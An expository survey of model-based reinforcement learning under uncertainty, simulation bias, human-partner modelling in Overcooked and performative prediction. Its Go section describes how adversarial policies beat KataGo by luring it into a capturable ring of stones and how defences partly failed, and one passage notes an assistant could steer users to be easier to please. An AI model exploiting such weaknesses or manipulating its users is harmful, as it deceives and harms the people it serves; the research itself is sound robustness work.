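A learned dynamics model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Like any simulator, it can supply unlimited practice, but it is reliable only near the states and actions in its training data. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) found that policies exploit this weakness, just as they exploit errors in a physics simulator, by moving to states where there is little data and the predictions are too favourable. Checking the model on held-out recordings doesn't solve the problem, because those recordings cover the same situations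 as the training data.

ME-TRPO, a method by Kurutach and colleagues, trains several networks on the same data, varying only their random starting weights and the order of the data. At each step of a simulated episode, a randomly chosen network predicts the next state, so the policy can't exploit one network's mistake for long. After every five policy updates, the program checks the share of networks in which the policy has improved. If that share falls below 70%, the program soon stops training the policy, uses it to collect new data and retrains the networks. Kurutach and colleagues report that, on simulated benchmark robots, ME-TRPO performs as well as leading methods without a learned model while using about a hundredth of the data.

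PETS, by Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, separates two sources of uncertainty. Some comes from noise in the system itself, and more data won't remove it. The rest comes from a lack of data. For the noise, each network predicts a variance σ² as well as a mean μ. For a single number s′, it learns both by minimising

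(μ − s′)² / σ² + log σ².

The first term is large if the network's prediction is wrong and its predicted variance is small, and the second is large if the predicted variance is large. To account for the lack of data, Chua and colleagues train five networks, each on its own random resample of the recordings. The networks' predictions are similar where data is plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere.

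PETS plans at each step instead of training a policy. It uses its networks to simulate many sequences of actions, picks the sequence with the best average reward and carries out the first action. In one version, a single network generates each simulated future from start to finish, so small differences between the networks can build up over time. On the simulated half-cheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much data as one standard method and less than a hundredth as much as another.

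### Penalising disagreement

ME-TRPO and PETS keep collecting data, so they can discover and correct a wrong prediction. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy must learn from a fixed set of recordings and has no such opportunity. MOPO, a method from 2020, therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the networks disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula:

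r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u measures the disagreement and λ sets how much it counts. An action that promises a reward of 10 with a disagreement of 3 is then worth 7 if λ = 1 and only 1 if λ = 3. *MOBODY* (2025) uses the same penalty with seven networks for the case where much of the data comes from a system with different dynamics from the target's.

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied the idea to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model has five output networks that share one recurrent network, which summarises the last 32 steps. The average of the five predictions becomes the next state, and the penalty depends on how far the five differ. The policy trains in 4,096 parallel simulated episodes of 100 steps each.

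The results depended strongly on λ. At 0.5 or less, the policy scored well in the learned model but failed on the dynamics that the model approximated, where the robot often hit the ground or couldn't walk at all. At 2 or more, the robot mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. A value of 1 worked, so the usable range is narrow. Li and colleagues found it by testing policies outside the learned model, which offline training is supposed to make unnecessary.

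With λ = 1, the method outperformed every alternative tested on a simulated arm, humanoid and ANYmal. The alternatives that ignored uncertainty were adequate for the arm when the data covered the task well, but they led to falls and collisions in the walking tasks.

Li and colleagues recorded about an hour of walking, or 180,000 transitions, on the physical robot while it followed random speed commands inside a safety boundary. They trained a policy on such data and ran it on the robot, but they show the result only in a video and give no success rate. In their appendix, they report that the real recordings alone were not enough for fully stable training, partly because they didn't include which feet were touching the ground. Adding simulated data, which includes these contacts, made the policy more robust. The disagreement penalty has therefore worked on a real robot, but this evidence doesn't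 show that it can replace a physics simulator.

### When the members agree and are wrong

The penalty works only if the networks disagree where they are wrong. In a hypothetical failure, a wheeled robot's recordings cover motor commands from 0 to 6 volts, and in that range its speed is 0.2 metres per second for each volt. Above 6 volts, which the recordings don't cover, the wheels slip, and at 10 volts the robot reaches only 0.5 metres per second.

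Five networks trained on these recordings all continue the straight line. For 10 volts they predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres per second. Their average of 2.0 is 1.5 too high, and their standard deviation is about 0.06, so the error is 24 times the disagreement. If the reward is the speed and λ = 1, the penalised reward is 1.94 at 10 volts and 1.2 at 6 volts, so the policy chooses 10 volts and gets 0.5. Only a λ of about 13 or more would prevent this, and a penalty that large would also rule out good actions in other places where the networks differ slightly.

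More networks wouldn't help. Suppose each network's error is c + dᵢ, where c is common to all of them and the dᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance v. The expected squared error of the average of K networks is then

c² + v/K.

Adding ensemble members shrinks only the second term, and the disagreement between them reflects only v. Here c is 1.5 and comes from the missing recordings. Similarly, several simulated users built from one language model could share a mistake about people.

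Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how far disagreement and error differ in the networks that Li and colleagues released. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error (1 is perfect), a better ranking than assuming that later predictions are worse would give.

But the disagreement was much smaller than the error. If the two had matched, about 68% of true values would have been within one standard deviation of the prediction. Only 16% were after one step, and 4.6% after 100 steps. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100. A larger λ can correct a constant factor, but not one that grows with the length of the forecast.

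The ensemble's design is partly the cause. The five members share 89% of their parameters, so they also share many errors, and they all continue from the same average prediction, which stops their differences from building up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, as PETS can, the proportion of true values within one standard deviation after 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

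Singh also trained new ensembles and tested them on recordings held out from training, again letting each member continue separately. The figure was 42% for five members with a shared network and 48% for three fully independent ones. The independent networks had more parameters in total, which may explain some of the improvement. Their 48% was still well below 68%, which is consistent with networks trained on the same data making some of the same mistakes.

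These measurements come from one robot, one gait and ten 20-second recordings. Singh didn't train any policies, so the effect on a robot's behaviour is unknown. It may be modest, because a penalty that ranks predictions correctly can still steer a policy away from the worst ones. But *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make policies worse, and only a narrow range of λ worked for Li and colleagues, which suggests that the size of the penalty matters.

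### The simulation optimisation bias

A policy can look better than it is even when every simulator is correct. In the earlier example, a robot pushes a puck on a table that is either rough or slippery. If the robot has no memory and can't use the medium push, the hard push (for rough tables) and the gentle push (for slippery ones) each succeed half the time over many tables.

An engineer trains the robot on a fixed set of n simulated tables, and training selects the push that works on the most tables. With two tables, there is a 50% chance that they are alike and the chosen push succeeds on both. Otherwise it succeeds on one. The average success rate in simulation is therefore 75%.

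| Simulated tables | Average success in simulation | Average success on new tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 50% |

The overestimate arises because the engineer uses the same tables to choose the push and to score it. Muratore, Gienger and Peters, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define this simulation optimisation bias for a set of n simulators. Let J(π) be the policy's average return over the whole distribution p, and let Ĵₙ(π) be its average over n simulators drawn from p. The bias is

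bₙ = E[ max over π of Ĵₙ(π) ] − max over π of J(π).

For two tables, it is 75 − 50 = 25 percentage points. It can't be negative, because the best policy for any set of simulators scores at least as well on that set as the policy that is best over the whole distribution, and the second policy's score on a random set equals, on average, its score over the whole distribution.

Nobody can compute bₙ directly for a real task, because J(π) is an average over infinitely many simulators. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how much a trained policy π loses compared with the best possible one:

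Ĝₙ(π) = max over π′ of Ĵₙ(π′) − Ĵₙ(π),

where the n simulators are new ones. On average, this estimate exceeds the policy's true loss by exactly bₙ, so it errs on the cautious side. With two tables, for instance, the hard push has a true loss of zero, since nothing does better than 50%, but its estimated loss averages 25 points.

Their algorithm, SPOTA, uses this estimate to decide when to stop training.

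1. The program trains a candidate policy on a small set of random simulators.
2. It draws a new set of simulators and trains a reference policy on them, starting from the candidate. It does this 20 times.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference policy in the reference's own simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and records how much better the reference does.
4. If a reference does worse than the candidate in some simulator, it looks for another reference that does better there, and otherwise counts the difference as zero.
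5. It computes an upper 95% confidence limit for the average difference. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, the program stops. Otherwise, it starts again with more simulators.

Each reference policy has trained in the simulators used for the test, which gives it an advantage over the candidate. This makes the comparison a strict test of the candidate, but only if the references are good. Reinforcement learning often finds mediocre policies, and mediocre references make the candidate's loss look smaller than it is. The method also takes a lot of compute, since every round trains 21 policies and uses only one.

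Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two physical machines. The first tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the second moves a cart to balance a pole. They compared SPOTA with EPOpt and with ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained the ordinary method in one simulator with the manufacturer's parameters, but varied gravity, masses, lengths, friction, motor properties and delay for SPOTA and EPOpt. Each policy had 40 trials on the ball machine, from eight starting positions, and ten on the cart.

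The policies trained in one simulator solved both tasks there, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every cart trial. The policies trained with SPOTA and EPOpt succeeded in most cases. This is evidence that EPOpt's policies can transfer to hardware. It is weaker evidence for SPOTA's stopping rule, because EPOpt also succeeded without one, and Muratore and colleagues didn't compare the estimated loss with the loss on the machines.

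Such a comparison might have failed, since the estimate applies only to systems drawn from p. All three methods lost more performance on the cart than on the ball machine. Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was the cart's worn plastic gear, whose effect none of their simulators included.

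## Why a human user is not one more physical parameter

Mathematically, a person can take the place of friction or mass in a simulator. Let s be the state, a the agent's action and h the person's action. The next state depends on both actions through a joint transition function T(s′ | s, a, h). If the person follows a fixed policy π_H, which gives the probability of each action h in state s, then the agent acts in an environment with the transition function

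P_H(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ π_H(h | s) × T(s′ | s, a, h).

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used this construction in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to train agents for a cooking game. They put a learned model of a human player into the game, treated its choices as part of the dynamics, and trained the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning. A different person gives a different P_H, just as different friction gives a different transition function. All three families of methods therefore still run, although engineers know much less about people than about friction.

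### No short list of parameters and no natural limit

Peng and colleagues randomised 95 parameters for their robot arm, each with a physical meaning and a default value. Carroll and colleagues modelled a human player with a small neural network that has about 8,700 adjustable numbers. None of these represents patience or skill, and multiplying one by four doesn't produce another plausible person. A designer can choose traits by hand, such as walking speed or a customer's persona, but has no manufacturer's figures to show which traits matter or how much they vary. Language models can play such personas, but they have measurable faults.

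An adversary that pushes a robot can be limited to a maximum force, which engineers can compare with the strength of the motors. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) looks for an equivalent limit on human movement. In its simulated task, a robot arm scratches an itch on a seated person's arm and loses reward for touching the person anywhere else. The adversary is a human policy π′, altered to lower the robot's reward R while staying similar to the original human policy π_H.

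He and colleagues saw no obvious value for how far π′ should be allowed to stray, so they tried many. Their adversary maximises

−R(π_R, π′) − λ D(π′ ‖ π_H),

where π_R is the robot's policy and D measures how different the two human policies are. A second network estimates D by learning to tell their movements apart. With λ = 0, the simulated person simply sabotages the robot, and with a large λ they move almost as before. Plotting the robot's failures against the naturalness of the movements gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means a more robust robot.

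A robot that almost always succeeded with its training partner failed on some movements that the network still rated as fairly natural. To check the search, He and colleagues had eight novices work with two of the robots in virtual reality, and one of the researchers tried to make the robots fail. At the same level of naturalness, the search found worse failures than the novices or the researcher did. They then compared four ways of training the robot.

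| Training | Area under the curve (lower is more robust) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Randomised human policies | 0.584 | 83% |
| Learned representation of varied human behaviour | 0.668 | 95% |
| Further training on failures found by the search | 0.473 | 100% |

Randomising the human policies made the robot somewhat more robust to odd movements but worse at helping people who moved normally. Training on the discovered failures avoided this trade-off, although the same search that found those failures was then used to score the robot. The curve measures departures from the original human policy, which came from training a simulated person and a robot together, so "natural" here means only similar to that simulated person.

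The itch task also has a hidden goal, because only the person knows where the itch is. In the earlier example of the rough and slippery tables, the robot always knew the target and could identify the table from one push. Two people can move in the same way but want different things. A robot can infer the goal from someone's movements only if it has already learned a good model of how people with different goals behave.

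### A partner's mistake in competition and in cooperation

Agents that train by playing against copies of themselves have beaten human experts at several competitive games without playing a human in training. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why this success may not carry over to cooperation. In both games, the agent chooses left or right, and then the person does.

In the first game, the person loses whatever the agent gains. The agent plans for the person's best reply and goes right, where it expects 3 points. If the person makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the second game, both players get the same payoff. The agent assumes the person will make the best choice, so it goes left and expects 8. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

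The difference holds in general. Let r(a, h) be the agent's payoff. A competitive agent that plans for the worst chooses the action a₁ with the highest minimum payoff, so

r(a₁, h) ≥ maxₐ minₕ r(a, h) for every h.

Its planned score is a floor that no opponent can push it below. A cooperative agent that plans for an ideal partner chooses the action a₂ with the highest possible payoff, so

r(a₂, h) ≤ maxₐ maxₕ r(a, h) for every h.

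Its planned score is a ceiling, and the inequality places no limit on how far below it the real score can fall.

A cooperative agent could instead plan for the worst partner. Suppose that going right in the second game yields 4 or 5, depending on the person's choice (these two payoffs are invented). The agent would then go right, which guarantees 4 but gives up the chance of 8. If the person makes the better choice with probability p on either side, going left yields 1 + 7p on average and going right yields 4 + p, so left is better when p is above one half. The agent therefore needs to know how often people make mistakes, which it can't learn by assuming either an ideal partner or the worst one.

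In longer tasks, worst-case planning can become useless. Carroll and colleagues designed one kitchen in which neither player can serve a dish alone. If the partner stands still, every policy scores 0, as every gait did on the slickest floor, so planning for the worst case gives no reason to choose one policy over another.

Self-play has a further problem in cooperative games, because two copies of an agent can settle on private conventions. In the card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and must rely on hints from each other. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

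### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. Some of the five kitchens were so cramped that the cooks easily collided, and others required them to divide the work.

For each kitchen, they recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people and split the recordings in half. They then trained one human model on each half by behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to imitate the recorded actions. They used the first model as a training partner and held out the second for testing.

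Carroll and colleagues trained three main kinds of agent. The first learned by self-play. The second learned in a population of three agents that trained with one another, and altered copies of the best agent regularly replaced the worst. The third trained with the cloned human model. In most kitchens, an agent that trained with this model from the start learned to let it do all the cooking, so they began with self-play and gradually introduced the model.

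The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves but far lower when paired with the held-out human model. With that partner, they struggled to match even the cloned model's score. The agent trained with the cloned model scored much higher and came closer to an agent trained with the held-out model itself. The test favoured training with the cloned model, because both human models came from the same method and similar recordings, so the cloned model was probably more like the held-out one than like a real person.

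Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model had a smaller advantage than in simulation, but it still had the highest average score in three kitchens and roughly equalled the best alternative in the other two. Over all the kitchens, it scored significantly higher than the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01). In some cases, a person paired with it scored significantly more than two people playing together.

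Whether the advantage over self-play is significant depends on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, many of them because the person wasn't trying to cook and mainly watched the agent or got in its way. They suspected that these participants wanted to see where the agent would break. When they included the uncooperative games, the advantage over population training remained significant, but the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Users of a real product also test its limits, so the analysis that includes these games may be closer to deployment.

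One likely reason for the weaker effect is that the cloned model imitated people poorly in two of the kitchens. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports a more extreme case from Hanabi, in which cloned players trained on limited data scored zero in 70.92% of three-player games among themselves. Reinforcement learning constrained to stay close to the cloned policy reduced this to 0.27%. The resulting players were more competent, but that alone doesn't show that they played like people.

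The other likely reason is that people adapted. In the most cramped kitchen, the self-play and population agents always took the same route to deliver soup, even when the person stood in the way, and people learned to move aside. The held-out model could not learn this, so the simulated test made those agents look less useful than they were with people. The cloned model didn't adapt either, so the agent trained with it had no chance to learn to make use of a partner who does.

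An ensemble of cloned models would probably not reveal the omission. All its members would be trained on games between two people, which contain no examples of how a person responds to one of these agents. They could therefore all make the same mistake, like the networks whose training data included no wheel slip.

A planning algorithm depended even more on an accurate human model. Carroll and colleagues' planner performed well when it had the exact model of its partner. When they gave it the cloned model and paired it with the held-out one, the two players got stuck in loops and often delivered little or no soup. The test itself partly caused the loops, because both human models had to act without randomness to keep the planning computation manageable.

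Carroll and colleagues also consider another explanation for their main result. The cloned model acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so it may expose the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembles a person. They doubt this because population training is supposed to have the same benefit and didn't help. But their population had only three agents with identical network designs, so it was a weak test of variety. Carroll and colleagues suggest a variant of domain randomisation, training with many human models that are individually inaccurate but together cover the range of human behaviour. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) describe self-play and simple population training as overfitting to the training partners. Later methods use more varied populations.

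### What superhuman Go programs show about competition

The guarantee in competitive games applies to the true worst-case policy, which self-play training may not find. In theory, idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play and is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself.

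The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 search simulations, or "visits", per move. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

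In terms of the first small game, KataGo got less than the 3 points it had estimated as its floor. The adversary's moves are weak by ordinary standards, but they lead to positions that KataGo misjudges. Unfamiliar behaviour can therefore defeat a self-play agent in competition as well as in cooperation.

KataGo's developers responded with a mild form of adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against new versions that used even a little search. After further training against those versions, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slight variation on the attack.

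In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced the usual convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

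| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | Ring of stones | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 version | Ring of stones | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring of stones, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
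| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring of stones, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring of stones | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, the program beat nearly all the attacks it had trained against, and the separately trained adversary's success fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096 visits. But that adversary needed less than 5% as much computation as the defended program. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

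Adversarial training protected KataGo mainly against the attacks used in training, even though Go should suit this method because its rules define exactly which moves an opponent can make. Designers of an assistant have no such list of a user's possible actions. Most users aren't trying to defeat the assistant, so the Go results apply more directly to the minority who are. People can also learn an attack from a machine. One of the researchers studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Other players have since used similar attacks against several Go programs.

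### Users who change after deployment

People changed how they played against Go programs because of a weakness in the programs' policies. More generally, deploying a policy can change the behaviour it was trained to handle. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

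Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that follows once a model with parameters θ is in use. Perdomo and colleagues define the model's performative risk as its expected loss on that data:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ).

In the reinforcement learning equivalent, the transition function P_π depends on the deployed policy π. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which the environment is the same for every policy, and gives recommender systems and autonomous driving as applications where the environment may change with the policy.

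In an invented example, a robot and a person meet at a narrow kitchen doorway, and the robot waits a fixed θ seconds for the person to pass. In recordings made before the robot arrived, people took 2 seconds. Once they learn that the robot waits, they stop hurrying and take y = 2 + 0.5θ seconds. Training penalises each meeting by (y − θ)² for a badly timed wait, plus y for the person's time.

The engineers fit the robot's waiting time to the recordings, deploy it, record people again once they have adapted, and retrain.

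| Version | Robot waits (s) | People then take (s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Second | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.75 |
| Third | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.81 |
| Fourth | 3.75 | 3.88 | 3.89 |
| After many more | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

In the original recordings, a 2-second wait by the robot adds only 2 seconds, but after deployment it adds 4. Randomising the person's time between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds would not prepare the robot for people who take 3. A range from 1 to 5 seconds would include the new habit, but the simulated person's time still wouldn't depend on how long the robot waits, so the robot couldn't learn from training that waiting longer makes people slower.

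Retraining has the same problem. Each new set of recordings contains people who have already adapted to the previous version, so the robot matches their pace. Its wait settles at 4 seconds, although a 3-second wait would give a lower loss. Perdomo and colleagues would call the 4-second wait performatively stable, because it is the best choice for the data it produces, and the 3-second wait performatively optimal, because it has the lowest performative risk.

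Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if people's response is weak enough. Suppose the distribution of data moves by at most ε for each unit change in the model's parameters. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most β, retraining converges when ε < γ/β. In the doorway example γ = β = 2, so each extra second of waiting must slow people by less than one second, and it slows them by half a second.

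When people respond abruptly to predictions, retraining may never settle. One of their examples fits a navigation app that predicts the chance of a traffic jam on a road. If the prediction is at least 50%, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If it is lower, they all take the road and cause a jam. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 0% and 100% forever, although the prediction with the lowest performative risk is exactly 50%. Even when retraining settles, the result can be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where it converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

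Policies that act over many steps are harder to stabilise than predictive models. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that existing guarantees assume that a small change in the policy changes the environment only slightly. This assumption is difficult to verify and can fail when other agents respond by suddenly switching strategy. Mandal drops it and has the learner draw a policy at random from a mixture for each episode. The mixture can then always reach a form of stability against small changes in the policy. But Mandal also constructs an environment in which, for every mixture, some very different policy would do better by a margin that never disappears. For prediction, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of online learning algorithms converges to performative stability.

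A simulator can represent adaptation if the person's memory is part of the state. The simulated person at the doorway would remember how long the robot usually waits and slow down accordingly. The transition function would again be the same for every policy, and ordinary reinforcement learning over many meetings could find that a 3-second wait is better. But the engineers would need to know how people respond to different waiting times, which the recordings made before deployment don't show.

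The designer also has to decide whether the policy should influence people at all. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, in which a model captures existing patterns better, from steering, in which it changes people's behaviour. A robot that chooses 3 seconds over 4 does so partly to make people hurry. That is probably harmless at a doorway, but an assistant could use the same method to make its users easier to please.

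This theory has had little testing on real users. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data in their experiments but simulated the applicants' responses with a formula. They also assume that people respond the same way each time the same model is deployed, but people may remember an earlier version and respond differently the second time.

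## Varied and adversarial simulated partners, tested with people

A cooperative agent can practise with a different simulated partner in every game, much as a robot arm can practise with a different friction in every episode. If q is a distribution over partner policies π_H, the agent trains to

maximise over π: E[ J(π, π_H) ], with π_H drawn from q.

This is the domain randomisation objective, with the partner in place of the simulator parameters. The hard part is choosing q, and researchers usually train the partners. Most of this work uses *Overcooked*, the cooking game from Carroll and colleagues' study.

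### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues designed Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) to provide partners that differ in convention and skill. Two cooks who meet head-on, for example, can pass by stepping to their left or to their right, as long as both follow the same convention. Skill matters because a useful agent must help beginners as well as experts.

1. The program trains 32 agents separately by self-play, each from different random starting weights. The agents never meet, so they can settle on different conventions.
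2. It saves three versions of each agent: untrained, at half its final score, and fully trained. This gives 96 partners from 32 training runs.
3. It freezes these partners and trains a new agent, which plays each game with a randomly drawn one.

The frozen partners can't learn to accommodate the new agent, so the new agent has to adapt to them. Its LSTM lets it use the early part of a game to infer what kind of partner it has.

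Strouse and colleagues measured how much each kind of variety contributed. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with three kinds of unfamiliar partner.

| Partners used in training | With a cloned human model | With varied self-play agents | With an untrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions of each agent | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
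| All three versions, varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained versions only, varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Strouse and colleagues found that less skilled partners were essential, while varied network designs helped only when those partners were missing. They removed the untrained and half-trained versions together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) assumes that people have at least basic skill, and instead saves its simulated partners at 35%, 70% and 100% of their best score.

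Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each person played 20 one-minute games, with agents and kitchens in shuffled order, and after every second game said which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a cloned human model (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred the FCP agent to all three. They delivered about as many soups with the population-trained agent as with the agent trained with the cloned model, but clearly preferred the agent trained with the cloned model, so the score doesn't measure everything people value in a partner.

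The recordings suggest why the FCP agent did well. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. In all but one kitchen, it also moved more than the other agents, probably because it got stuck behind people less often.

The comparison with the cloned model was less demanding than it sounds, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen, and the cloned training partner learned from half of that data.

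### Rewarding partners for being different

Separate training runs don't guarantee different habits, because many of them may find the same easy way to share a kitchen. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore reward the partners for variety. They describe their method as domain randomisation over partners' policies. For a population of n policies, they define the average policy

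π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s).

Whenever an agent takes action a in state s, it receives a bonus of −α log π̄(a | s) on top of the game's reward. An action that the population takes half the time earns a bonus of 0.7α, and one that it takes 5% of the time earns 3α. The average bonus is α times the entropy of π̄, which is high when the population as a whole spreads its choices evenly.

The entropy can be equally high whether partners have different habits or act randomly. Suppose the population consists of two cooks who can pass the agent on the left or the right. If both always go left, the entropy is 0. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, it reaches its maximum of 0.69, but it is also 0.69 if each cook tosses a coin every time. An agent can learn to recognise a firm habit, but it can't predict a coin toss from earlier ones. In a video of one of Zhao and colleagues'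 populations, a cook puts an onion down in a random spot.

Zhao and colleagues also train the final agent more often with harder partners. They rank the partners from easiest (1) to hardest (n) and draw each with a probability proportional to its rank to the power β. With three partners, the hardest gets half of the games when β = 1 and three quarters when β = 3. A higher β therefore shifts the focus of training from the average return towards the worst case. Zhao and colleagues prove that if some partner in the population is close enough to a person's policy, the agent's worst score over the population gives a lower bound on its score with that person. The proof doesn't establish whether the population contains such a partner.

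Zhao and colleagues tested the agents with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Averaged over five kitchens, teams with the maximum-entropy agent scored higher than teams with any other agent and about as high as two people playing together. The comparison is weakened because the scores for self-play and ordinary population training came from the participants in Carroll and colleagues' earlier study, and because Zhao and colleagues used ten agents for FCP instead of the original 32.

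### Sabotage and secret handshakes

Adversarial training, which seems a more direct way to find difficult partners, trains a partner to lower the team's score. That partner can succeed by standing in front of the pot, and the agent then learns nothing about working with people who are trying to help.

Researchers have tried to exclude saboteurs by requiring every partner to play well with a copy of itself. A partner π_P then trains to

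maximise over π_P: J(π_P, π_P) − J(π_P, π),

which is its self-play score minus its cross-play score with some other policy π. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, explain how a partner can satisfy this objective and still sabotage the game. It learns a handshake, a sequence of moves that only a copy of itself would answer correctly.

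For example, a partner might start each game by stepping left twice. If the other cook does the same, the two cook normally and score 160. If not, the partner blocks the pot and the score is 0. The difference of 160 is the largest this partner could achieve, but nobody trying to make soup would play this way.

CoMeDi, a method from 2023, discourages handshakes by starting games from a mixture of positions from self-play and cross-play. A policy then can't reliably tell from the opening moves whether the other cook is a copy of itself. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, the resulting policies are still rigid and work poorly with new partners.

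### GAMMA: partners from a generative model

GAMMA, the method introduced in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), avoids the problem by imitating existing partners instead of training new ones to be difficult. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses data into a short code and the other reconstructs the data from that code.

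1. Existing simulated partners play 100,000 games with one another. Recorded games between people can also serve as data.
2. The encoder turns each game into a code z of 16 numbers that summarises how a cook plays. The decoder receives z and the game so far, and predicts that cook's next action.
3. To train the cooperative agent, the program draws a new random z for each game, and the decoder plays the partner with that code.

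The two networks train together to

maximise E[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, history) ] − β KL( q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I) ),

where p is the decoder's probability for the action the cook actually took and q is the encoder's distribution over codes. The first term rewards accurate imitation. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution should decode into a plausible cook, often one whose style lies between those of two existing partners. The code plays the role of the simulator parameters in domain randomisation, except that none of its 16 numbers has a known meaning.

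If a small set of games between people is available, Liang and colleagues fine-tune the model on those games. They then sample z near the games' average code, so that the simulated partners play more like people.

Eighty people tested nine agents by playing one-minute games with them in random order. In one kitchen, Counter Circuit, the cooks can walk around a central counter in either direction or pass ingredients across it. The harder kitchen, Multi-Strategy Counter, adds tomatoes, and a cook who puts the wrong ingredient in a pot can ruin the soup. The table gives the average team scores.

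| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Multi-Strategy Counter | Multi-Strategy Counter, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
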